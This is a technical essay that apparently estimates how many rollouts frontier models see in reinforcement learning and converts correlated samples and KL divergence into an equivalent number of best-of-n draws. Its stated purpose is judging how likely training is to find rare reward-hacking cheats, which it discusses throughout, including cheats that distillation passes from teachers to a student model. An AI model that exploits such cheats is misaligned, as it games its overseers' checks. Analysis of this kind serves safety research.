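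The training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash required "millions of concurrent sandbox instances". This is a figure for one moment, and converting it to a total requires two more numbers:

sandboxes created = average number running at once × duration ÷ average lifetime

Keeping two million sandboxes running all day would take 16 million sandboxes if each lasted three hours, and 144 million if each lasted 20 minutes. Peak figures are also poor substitutes for averages. A DSec unit reached about 380,000 sandboxes at once, and the median container lasted 17.4 minutes. At that peak and lifetime, the unit would create 31 million sandboxes a day, about ten times the number it actually serves. The peaks are evidently short, and the average lifetime must be longer than the median, since one sandbox in a hundred ran for more than three hours.

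### Specialists that teach one model

A sandbox total for one product can cover the training of many models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert learns from examples and then goes through its own reinforcement learning. In the last stage, called *distillation*, DeepSeek trains a single model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts (its teachers).

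Kimi K3 had nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had more than 40.

Rollouts by the mathematics expert never update the coding expert. If Kimi K3's 20 million rollouts were spread evenly over nine teachers, each would have had about 2.2 million, and that smaller number limits how far selection could push any one teacher from its starting point. The full 20 million still matters for the chance that a rare cheat appears somewhere, because the student can inherit a habit from any of its teachers. For cheating on coding tasks, the relevant count includes only the coding teachers' rollouts.

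Teachers may share part of their training history, because Moonshot began with a large token budget per problem and lowered it to produce the lower-effort models. If they do, a low-effort coding model also carries the effects of the earlier high-effort training, and Kimi K3 had three long lines of training rather than nine short ones, with up to 6.7 million rollouts behind the last model in each line.

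DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a more complicated training history. DeepSeek merged models from parallel training runs into one and started new runs from the result. Suppose it merged the models from two runs of a million rollouts each, then trained the merged model on another million. The final model would be the product of three million rollouts, but the longest continuous sequence would contain only two million. Each parallel run could find something useful, but neither could build on the other's findings before the models were merged.

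Distillation also produces rollouts, but these should not be counted. For Kimi K3, the student wrote its own answers and received a reward for each token based on how the student's probability for that token compared with the teacher's. DeepSeek's procedure has a similar aim. The reward does not measure success at the task in either case, so distillation does not search for high proxy scores. It passes on what the teachers' search found, including any cheats, because a student that closely matches its teacher will also match its probability of cheating. These rollouts still use sandboxes and processors, which is another reason why infrastructure totals overstate the count.

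### A ceiling for closed laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not usually publish step counts or sandbox totals for their leading models. An outsider can still work out how many rollouts a given amount of compute could produce.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. An operation here is one addition or multiplication. To write one token, a model needs about two operations for each of its *active parameters*, the ones that take part in processing that token. In many current models these are a small fraction of the total. *Kimi K3* (2026), the abstract of Moonshot's technical report, gives 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. The ceiling is then:

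rollouts ≤ (training operations × share spent on sampling) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per rollout)

Suppose a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁵, goes to sampling. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters, about the same as Kimi K3, needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it could generate 5 × 10¹³ tokens. At 30,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 1.7 billion rollouts.

Anthropic has not published the last three inputs, so each should be estimated as a range. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

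| Changed assumption | Ceiling on rollouts |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 billion |
| 1% of operations spent on sampling | 170 million |
| 50% of operations spent on sampling | 8.3 billion |
| 16 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 billion |
| 49 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.4 billion |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 170 million |
| 3,000 tokens per rollout | 17 billion |
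| 300,000 tokens per rollout | 170 million |
| 1 million tokens per rollout | 50 million |
| 10²⁵ training operations in total | 170 million |

The share of operations used for sampling cannot rise much above the values in the table. Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, compared with two for writing it. A program that trains once on every rollout therefore uses at most a quarter of its operations for sampling, even if it does nothing except reinforcement learning, which would allow up to 4.2 billion rollouts. If the program samples three rollouts for each one it trains on, the share rises to a half and the maximum to 8.3 billion. Real models also use some of their operations for pretraining, in which they learn to predict ordinary text.

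The length of a rollout is harder to estimate. Amazon's agents mostly had a budget of 16,384 tokens after the prompt, and R1-Zero's answers could reach 32,768 for most of its training, so 30,000 is a reasonable figure for work of that kind. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were trained on contexts of up to a million tokens. As agents take on longer tasks, the same amount of compute produces fewer rollouts, so a laboratory could spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and still generate fewer of them.

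Most of the factors the formula omits would lower the result. Processing a long context takes extra operations, and an agent also reads the files and messages that its tools return. But the ceiling could be too low if Anthropic's figure excludes the operations used for sampling. Kaplan's statement also covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may exceed it.

The same reasoning works for an open model. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token and sampling takes two, so the number of active parameters cancels out. If DeepSeek spent a tenth as many operations on sampling as on pretraining, the model could write 3 × 0.1 × 33 trillion tokens, or about 10 trillion. That makes about 330 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each. The tenth is again an assumption, but the number of pretraining tokens is published.

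The ceiling of 1.7 billion rollouts is probably far above the true count. Kimi K3 has about as many active parameters as the model in the example, but its 20 to 51 million sandbox rollouts are only 1% to 3% of that ceiling. Counting rollouts outside sandboxes would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

Amazon's experience suggests why practice falls so far short. Its 122 runs used a small model, with 3 billion active parameters, and took about 21,400 processor-hours. They averaged 58 rollout sandboxes per processor-hour. In three of the four campaigns, the part of the system that updates the model spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for data. At Amazon's pace, 10,000 processors would need four months to generate 1.7 billion rollouts. A leading laboratory has more processors and may use them better, but its models are much larger.

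For a closed frontier model of 2026, tens or hundreds of millions of rollouts therefore seem more likely than billions, though billions are feasible if the rollouts are short. The difference matters for the bounded-search objection. If the base policy produces a particular cheat once in a billion attempts, 20 million attempts would have a 2% chance of including it, and 1.7 billion would have a chance of about 80%. These probabilities are for independent draws from the base policy, but in training, rollouts for the same task often resemble one another and the policy changes with every step.

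## Correcting for samples that resemble one another

Suppose a model starts with a plan to fill Arbital's cauldron by carrying buckets, then writes a million versions of that plan. The versions differ in wording and small choices, so the best will be somewhat better than the average. But none of them will use a hose, no matter how well it would score. A million plans each written from scratch would include hoses, pumps and perhaps the plan that floods the workplace.

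The search loses more when more of each candidate's score comes from something it shares with the others. The usual measure of this is the correlation between the scores, ρ, which is 0 when the scores are unrelated and 1 when all candidates always score the same.

### When every pair is equally similar

In the simplest model, every pair of candidates has the same correlation and the scores are normal. Each score is then a sum of two parts:

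score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × individual part

The shared part is the same for every candidate in the pool, while the individual part varies between candidates. The two parts and the score all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Picking the best candidate cannot improve the shared part, because every candidate has the same one. It can only find a high individual part. The expected maximum of independent normal scores is their standard deviation times a number that depends only on *n*, a standard fact that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. The expected maximum of the correlated pool is therefore √(1 − ρ) times that of an independent one. With the approximation √(2 ln *n*) from earlier, this becomes

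√(1 − ρ) × √(2 ln *n*) = √(2 ln *n*^(1−ρ))

so effective n is roughly *n*^(1−ρ). In other words, correlation removes a share ρ of the bits of selection. A million candidates provide 20 bits if they are independent and 10 bits if ρ is 0.5, which makes them worth about a thousand independent draws. Their expected best score falls from 4.9 to 3.4 standard deviations. (Exact expected maxima give an effective n of about 2,000, because √(2 ln *n*) is only approximate.)

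Survey statisticians have a much harsher formula for the same situation. People in one household tend to answer alike, so a survey of *n* people from it is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. For a million draws and a ρ of 0.5, that is 2.

The formula is correct for averages. Averaging a million scores cancels the individual parts but not the shared part, so the average is as uncertain as the average of two independent scores. Selecting the best candidate, however, gains only from the individual parts, which are still a million independent draws. The best of two independent candidates would average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, far below the actual 3.4.

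The discount is smaller for a rare event, such as a cheat that needs a score above some very high level, than for the expected best score. In a few pools the shared part happens to be large and lifts all the candidates towards that level. If one draw in a billion exceeds the level, a million independent draws have a one in 1,000 chance of including one that does. With a ρ of 0.5, the chance is about one in 4,000, the same as for 250,000 independent draws. A pool equivalent to only one or two thousand independent draws for its expected best score can therefore be equivalent to 250,000 for its chance of containing a very rare candidate.

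Assuming independence gives close to the highest possible chance of such events. A proof in *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) implies that correlation can raise the chance of exceeding a given level by a factor of at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.6. Ignoring correlation can therefore overstate the chance of a rare cheat many times over, but can understate it by no more than that factor, as long as each draw has the assumed probability.

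### How other fields count dependent trials

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, deals with measurements that arrive in order, such as daily rainfall. Its correction is the *extremal index* θ, a number between 0 and 1. If *F*(*u*) is the probability that one measurement stays at or below a high level *u*, then

P(all *n* stay at or below *u*) ≈ *F*(*u*)^(θ*n*)

so effective n is θ*n*. Bai and Düker (2025), in *On extremes for Gaussian subordination*, give the formal definition. They take a level so high that *n* measurements exceed it τ times on average. As *n* grows, the chance of no exceedance approaches e^(−τ) for independent measurements and e^(−θτ) for dependent ones.

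The extremal index, θ, is usually the reciprocal of the average cluster size. In an example from *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), extremes typically come in clusters of three, and the index is 1/3. The method assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout and, in most applications, that distant measurements are nearly independent. *Modeling Multiday Extreme Precipitation Across Eastern Australia* (2024) estimates the index for rainfall stations, where wet days come in runs. A common correction there is to keep one value from each run, fit a model to those values, and multiply the resulting return times by 1/θ.

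A system that keeps revising one draft produces a similar series, since each version resembles the one before. If high scores come in runs of five, a million versions count as 200,000 independent ones. That is a reduction of only 2.3 bits, compared with 10 in the equal-correlation example.

Correlated scores can still have an index of 1, which means no discount. For two normal scores with any correlation below 1, the chance that the second exceeds a given level when the first does falls to zero as the level rises. An extremely high score needs an exceptional individual part as well as a good shared one, and its neighbour is unlikely to have both. Bai and Düker cite a classical condition for a whole sequence. If the correlation between two scores, multiplied by the logarithm of the distance between them, shrinks to zero as that distance grows, the maximum behaves as it would for independent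 scores. The equal-correlation pool fails this condition because its correlation is the same at every distance.

In *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for scores attached to pairs of items, where two scores are correlated only if their pairs share an item. The largest score still behaves as if all the scores were independent unless that correlation comes very close to 1/2, its highest possible value. All these results are limits for very large samples. But in a real log, normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours will show clear runs above any level that the scores reach often enough to study.

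Geneticists face the problem when they test many DNA markers for a link to a disease, because people tend to inherit neighbouring markers together. A common approach starts from the eigenvalues of the markers' correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. Li and Ji proposed this formula in 2005:

effective tests = Σ [ (1 if λ ≥ 1, otherwise 0) + (λ − ⌊λ⌋) ]

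Here λ runs over the eigenvalues, and ⌊λ⌋ is λ rounded down. Four markers that form two identical pairs have eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so they count as two tests. If the 100 markers in a gene count as 20 tests, each marker has to reach a significance level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, rather than 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The formula assumes that the correlation matrix captures all the relevant dependence and that the same count is right at every significance level.

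Particle physicists dropped the second assumption. When they look for a particle of unknown mass, they check for an excess of events at every mass in a range, and neighbouring masses share many of the same events. Their correction is the *trials factor*:

trials factor = P(an excess this large anywhere in the range) / P(an excess this large at one given mass)

Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells showed in 2010 that, for a smooth scan and a strong signal, the trials factor is about 1 + √(π/2) × 𝒩 × *Z*, where 𝒩 is the number of independent regions in the range and *Z* is the significance at the best mass, in standard deviations. Ten regions and a *Z* of 5 give a factor of about 64. When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012, its excess had a significance of 5.9 standard deviations at the best mass and about 5.1 over the full search range, a trials factor of roughly 100.

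The trials factor grows with *Z*, so the same data contain more effective trials when the signal is more extreme. The trials factor of the equal-correlation pool also grows, from about 100,000 at a level that one draw in 20 million exceeds to about 250,000 at a level that one draw in a billion exceeds.

In finance, the candidates are trading strategies tested on past prices. Analysts rank them by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by the volatility of the returns. The best of many worthless strategies will look good by luck. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced the *deflated Sharpe ratio* in 2014 to correct for this. They first estimate the best ratio that luck alone would produce:

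benchmark = √*V* × [ (1 − γ) *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*)) ]

*V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, γ is about 0.577, and *z* converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The deflated ratio is the probability that a strategy no better than the benchmark would score below the reported result, given the length and shape of its record. For *M* strategies with average correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is *N* = ρ + (1 − ρ)*M*. If *V* is 0.5, the benchmark is 1.8 for 100 independent strategies. An average correlation of 0.5 lowers *N* to 50.5 and the benchmark to 1.6.

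If all pairs of strategies are equally correlated, this procedure applies the discount twice. A shared component narrows the spread of the measured ratios, which reduces *V* before anyone adjusts *N*. The same error is easy to make with a model's scores. Measuring the spread within one pool of similar answers already removes the shared part, so reducing *n* as well would correct for it twice.

Applied to a million normal scores with an equal correlation of 0.5, these methods give very different counts:

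| Method | What it estimates | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| Survey formula | Precision of the average | 2 |
| *n*^(1−ρ) | Expected best score | 1,000 |
| Trials factor at one in 20 million | Chance of a rare high score | 100,000 |
| Trials factor at one in a billion | Chance of a rarer high score | 250,000 |
| Li and Ji's formula | Number of tests to correct for | 500,000 |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio's *N* | Number of trials to correct for | 500,000 |

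The last two are rules of thumb and are too high here even for rare events. Someone testing a discovery can tolerate this, because it only makes the standard of evidence stricter. Only the second row is right for estimating the best score a search will reach.

### Repeated samples from one model

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) propose that anyone who samples a language model repeatedly should report an "effective number of samples". They calculate it with the survey formula, using ρ for the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same problem.

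They applied it to published logs in which two Llama 3 models answered each of a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. The correlation between answers to the same problem was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 answers to one problem gave only about as much information about a model's average accuracy as two independent answers would, because all the answers to a problem share its difficulty. If a model nearly always fails one problem and nearly always solves another, repeating those two problems reveals little about its accuracy on a third.

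The correlation almost disappears when the problem is held fixed. In a second log, a small Llama model answered each of 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed from session to session, and the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. Bay and Yearick state that their formula is exact only for averages and does not limit the chance that at least one answer is right. In this log, the 256 answers to a typical problem were only as varied as 13 equally common answers, and majority voting stopped improving at 45% accuracy. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose to 88%.

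Separate answers to one prompt from an unchanged model therefore need no correlation discount, if the reference is the same model on the same prompt. A thousand draws still count as a thousand when most of them look alike, but they cover only a small range of answers because the model's distribution is narrow. A discount is needed when the candidates share something beyond the model and prompt, such as an opening paragraph, a plan or an earlier draft, or when the model that writes the answers has a narrower distribution than the base policy that defines effective n.

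Other measurements of correlated models are easy to misuse because they sound like measurements of search. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models judging answers was worth 2.18 independent votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Both papers apply the survey formula properly, because votes and ratings are averaged. Neither result measures how many candidates a best-of-n search explores.

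Dependence between samples can also help a search. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the random numbers behind a batch of answers evenly, so that the answers overlap less, but each answer still follows the model's own distribution. A batch sampled this way needed 25% to 47% fewer answers than an independent batch to have the same chance of including a correct one. A hundred such answers are therefore worth about 133 to 189 independent ones for that purpose.

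### How varied the samples are

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and converted them into vectors (embeddings) to compare their meanings. In 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity was above 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

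Two texts can be similar in topic and style and still get very different scores, so the similarity threshold of 0.8 can't be used as ρ. Doing so would make a million responses worth about 16. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) also showed that the threshold is too easy to reach. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the responses still repeat one another to some extent.

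Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and labelled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Weighted by how common each comparison was, the set was as varied as a set of 6.2 equally common comparisons, or 1.9 if they included only responses that committed to one metaphor. A search for an unusual high-scoring answer depends on the long tail of rare comparisons that made up the rest.

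Training causes much of the narrowing, but studies disagree about which stage is responsible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages, sampling 16 answers per prompt at each stage on 15 kinds of task. One of their four measures of variety, the Vendi score, is computed from eigenvalues, much like the genetic test counts, but uses a matrix of similarities between texts. By this measure, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as about 3.4 completely different ones, and this fell to about 1.8 after full training.

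In the version of Olmo trained to reason at length, most of the loss of diversity came from imitating worked examples written by two other models. That stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity, measured by the average difference in meaning between two answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning then restored 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, imitation removed 38%, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers removed 23%, and reinforcement learning removed 5%. When the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without the other stages, the model kept 93% of its diversity.

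d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found a much larger effect from reinforcement learning. They built puzzles with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checking program that identified which solution an answer used. They trained a small model with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on five kinds of puzzle, and it ended up using fewer distinct solutions in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, that fell to as few as 22.

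The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared the meanings of all answers, right and wrong, while d'Aliberti and colleagues counted different solutions among correct answers only. The second measure is usually more relevant to a search, which loses little by missing wrong answers that would have scored badly anyway.

Narrowing arises even though the reward is the same for every correct solution. A solution that is slightly more common at first appears in more rollouts, so training reinforces it more often, and it becomes more common still. A rare solution may stop appearing in rollouts, and training then cannot reinforce it. But when d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally, both accuracy and diversity improved.

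The leading models of 2026 already give very few different solutions to these puzzles. All seven that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested used the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 equally common solutions, although some puzzles had as many as 355. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs eight times each without a mistake, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. More sampling helped little, as 512 attempts at Python problems with several hundred possible solutions produced between one and four of them.

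These counts cannot simply replace *n* either. If the score depends only on which colouring the model picks, 512 attempts that produce two colourings yield just two scores, and further sampling will rarely add a third. If the score also depends on the accompanying explanation, all 512 attempts may score differently. Diversity figures indicate that *n* probably needs a discount, but estimating its size requires the scores.

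For a given behaviour, the discount is the trained model's probability of producing it divided by the base policy's. If the base policy tries an unusual approach once in a million attempts and the trained model tries it once in 100 million, each rollout from the trained model counts as a hundredth of a draw from the base policy for finding that approach. Training can also raise the ratio above one by making a high-scoring approach more common.

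### Measuring the discount from logged scores

Someone with a log of scores and access to the base policy does not need to choose a value for ρ, because they can infer directly from the winners' scores how many independent draws the search was equivalent to.

1. Label each logged candidate with its score, its prompt, its contest and anything it shares with other candidates, such as an earlier draft. Delete copies created by retries or caching, but keep identical answers that the model wrote separately.

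2. Sample about a thousand independent answers per prompt from the base policy and score them with the same proxy. This is the reference pool.

3. Find the share of reference scores that each contest's winner beats, and average it over contests of the same size. Call the average *u*. The best of *N* independent draws beats an average share of *N*/(*N* + 1), so effective n is *u*/(1 − *u*). If the winners of 64-candidate contests beat 97% of the pool on average, effective n is about 32, and the discount is one half.

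4. Check for ties, which are common when a program stores scores at low precision. In the pools behind *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), only 6% to 40% of the scores were distinct, and ties lower the average rank of the winner. The remedy is to give tied scores their average rank, calculate the expected rank of the best of *N* from the pool itself, and find the *N* that matches the log. With the pool's *M* ranks sorted from lowest to highest, the *k*-th is the best of *N* draws with probability C(*k* − 1, *N* − 1)/C(*M*, *N*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. As *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes, a pool can only supply best-of-n values up to its own size. If most winners beat every reference score, the result is a lower bound.

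5. Find the cause by shuffling. Build artificial contests of 64 from candidates that answer the same prompt but share no earlier draft. If their winners beat about 98.5% of the pool, as 64 independent draws would, the discount came from the shared drafts. If they still beat only 97%, the model itself has become narrower than the base policy.

6. For a rare cheat, count how many groups of rollouts contain it. Consider 10,000 groups of 16 rollouts with 160 cheats in total. If the cheats were independent, they would be spread over about 159 groups. If they occur in only 40, each affected group has four on average, and the 160,000 rollouts had as many separate chances to find the cheat as about 40,000 independent ones. This is the blocks method for the extremal index, which Robert et al., in *Sliding blocks estimator for the extremal index*, refine by using overlapping blocks. For scores logged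 in sequence, such as successive revisions of a draft, the free software that Northrop (2026), in *Introducing exdex*, describes will estimate the index. The estimate should be repeated at several thresholds, because a discount measured at moderately high scores may be too large for the most extreme ones.

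## Converting optimizer steps into an equivalent number of draws

Similarity between candidates usually lowers effective n. Training can raise it enormously, because an optimizer step changes the distribution from which the program draws every later sample, rather than adding one sample to a pool.

Suppose a run of 1,000 steps ends with a model whose typical answer scores as well as the best of a million draws from the base policy. Effective n multiplies when each round builds on the last, so it is more accurate to say that each step multiplied it by about 1.014 than that each step added 1,000 draws. At that rate, the first step added about a hundredth of a draw and the last added about 14,000.

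The same arithmetic applies to a single habit. If a habit appears in one in a million responses and each optimizer step raises its odds by 1%, it appears in about 2% of responses after 1,000 steps and in 99.8% after 2,000.

Training cannot directly reward a behavior it has not sampled, and at 512 rollouts per step, a behavior that appears in one in a million rollouts turns up about once in 2,000 steps. It may still spread if it resembles something that is rewarded more often. Other steps contribute nothing or undo the effects of earlier ones. Because a step does not correspond to a fixed number of draws, estimating the equivalent number requires comparing the model before and after the run.

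### From KL divergence to draws

The usual comparison is the KL divergence of the trained policy π from the base policy π₀:

KL = average of ln [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] over answers *y* that the trained model writes

If every answer the trained model writes is 1,000 times as likely as it was before training, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Give each answer a rank *u*, the share of the base policy's answers that it beats. If scores never tie, the base policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of *n* draws has a rank below *u* with probability *u*ⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection makes an answer of rank *u* more likely. Its logarithm is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. The average of ln *u* for the winner is −1/*n*, which gives

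KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For large *n* the last term is close to 1, so *n* ≈ e^(KL + 1).

| KL divergence, in nats | Equivalent draws | Highest possible rise in the average score, in standard deviations (normal scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 400 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 6.3 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10²² | 10 |

The last column uses a theorem from *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). If the base policy's scores are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are at least as thin as a normal distribution's, no training method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation for normal scores. Fatter tails loosen this limit. The theorem also gives the minimum KL for a given gain, so a run that raised the average score by 6 standard deviations must have moved the policy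 by at least 18 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Mroueh found a second proof that also covers tied scores. Selection cannot make an answer with base probability ε more than 1/ε times as likely, because no probability exceeds 1. If the best possible answer has a base probability of one in 1,000, the true KL divergence therefore never exceeds 6.9 nats, while the formula gives 12.8 for a million draws. The formula is accurate when the base policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice in *n* attempts, which is normal for long answers. Since the formula never understates the KL divergence of a best-of-n search, inverting it gives the smallest number of draws that could have produced the measured value.

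### Why anyone expects the conversion to work for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't choose the best answer from a set of candidates, so applying the formula to a trained model needs further justification. The justification is for an idealized version of training, which finds the policy with the highest average score among those within a fixed KL divergence of the base policy. That policy's probability for each answer is the base probability multiplied by e^(α × score), for some constant α, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

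Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that this ideal policy and best-of-n become equivalent as answers get longer, if *n* = e^KL. Their proof assumes that each token is independent of earlier tokens and that the score is a sum of scores for individual tokens. Neither is true of a language model solving a problem. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, allowed each token to depend on a fixed window of earlier ones and the score to depend on neighbouring states. They proved only that the difference between the two distributions, divided by the length of the answer, shrinks to zero, so the total difference may still be sizeable for a long answer. For single-token outputs, they found that the two methods match exactly only if the scores' distances below a maximum follow an exponential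 distribution.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a more useful result for estimators. It compares policies by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from the base policy. At any given KL divergence, best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate any policy can reach, and the gap shrinks as *n* grows. A measured KL divergence is therefore nearly a true ceiling on effective *n*, as long as the estimator judges the model by its average rank against the base policy. If a run moved the policy by 5 nats, the policy's typical answer can't rank much higher than the best of 400 draws.

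This ceiling does not apply to the chance of one particular rare behaviour. If the base policy produces a certain cheat once in a billion attempts, and the trained policy cheats half the time but otherwise behaves exactly as before, the KL divergence is only 9.7 nats, which converts to about 43,000 draws. But best-of-43,000 would find the cheat only about once in 23,000 searches, and finding it half the time would take nearly 700 million draws. The KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's answers, and half of those are distributed as before, so it can be small even when one specific exploit has become far more common.

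### Drift that the score ignores

KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the score. Suppose the base policy solves a problem half the time, using any of 1,000 equally likely correct answers. A model that always answers correctly and keeps all 1,000 answers equally likely has moved by ln 2, or 0.7 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this policy, which is the base policy with the wrong answers filtered out, is the closest one that always passes. A model that always gives the same correct answer has moved by ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats. The formula converts 0.7 nats to about 4 draws and 7.6 nats to about 5,400, although the two models have the same pass rate.

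Gao and colleagues ran into the problem in 2022 when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n on the same reward models. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly like ln *n*, but the KL divergence of their reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty on drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under that pattern, doubling the length of a run that has moved 10 nats takes it to 40 nats and raises the implied number of draws from about 60,000 to more than 10¹⁷. Their rewards did not grow nearly that fast. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they concluded that KL divergence was an inadequate measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores but reached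 a higher peak in the gold score.

Long outputs make the problem worse because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is barely noticeable in any one sentence, but over 10,000 tokens it comes to 100 nats, or about 10⁴⁴ draws. If the model writes answers twice as long in the same style, the nats double and the implied number of draws is roughly squared. An estimator who finds a KL figure in a training log should first check whether it is per token or per answer.

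Much of the drift in reasoning models is concentrated at a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of two trained models with those of their 32-billion-parameter base model. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one model and more than 98% in the other.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the benefit comes from those few places. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 competition problems, but replaced its preferred next token with that of its trained counterpart wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the hybrid 18.4%, so the substituted tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. An early substitution affects everything the base model writes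 afterwards, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Their figures allow a test of the KL conversion. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed. The base model preferred a different token at each of those positions, so it gave the borrowed one a probability of at most a half, and each borrowed token adds at least ln 2 to the KL divergence. The total is at least 170 nats, which converts to more than 10⁷⁴ draws. But the base model solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so drawing fewer than 16 answers per problem and using a program to pick out correct ones would have matched the hybrid's 18.4%.

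Agents drift even further. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio between a trained agent's probability of producing a whole sequence of terminal commands and reasoning and its base model's probability of producing the same sequence. The logarithm of that ratio averaged about 228 over the trained agent's successful attempts. This average isn't quite a KL divergence, because it leaves out the failures, but putting it in the formula would give about 10⁹⁹ draws. Each step of those attempts was fairly ordinary for the base model. The number is so large because any exact sequence of thousands of tokens is improbable, but the base model could have succeeded through many other sequences.

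A higher KL divergence also doesn't show that one training method selected harder than another. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models with similar performance on a new task can be at very different distances from the base policy. Reinforcement learning tended towards the nearest solutions, while training on worked examples could end up arbitrarily far away. KL estimates contain sampling error too, because they come from a finite number of answers. Gui and colleagues saw large changes in response length that did not show up in their KL estimates.

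A low KL divergence is therefore informative about typical scores because it rules out a large effective n, but a high KL divergence is compatible with almost any effective n, even a very small one.

### Matching the scores directly

The definition of effective n suggests a more direct method, which is to sample the base policy until the best of *n* draws does as well as one answer from the trained model. For a pass/fail score on one problem, this takes only two pass rates. If the base policy passes with probability *p* and the trained model with probability *q*, setting 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to *q* gives

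*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Raising an outcome's probability from 1% to 90% is equivalent to 229 draws. If training makes a one-in-a-billion exploit appear in 10% of attempts, the increase is equivalent to about 105 million draws.

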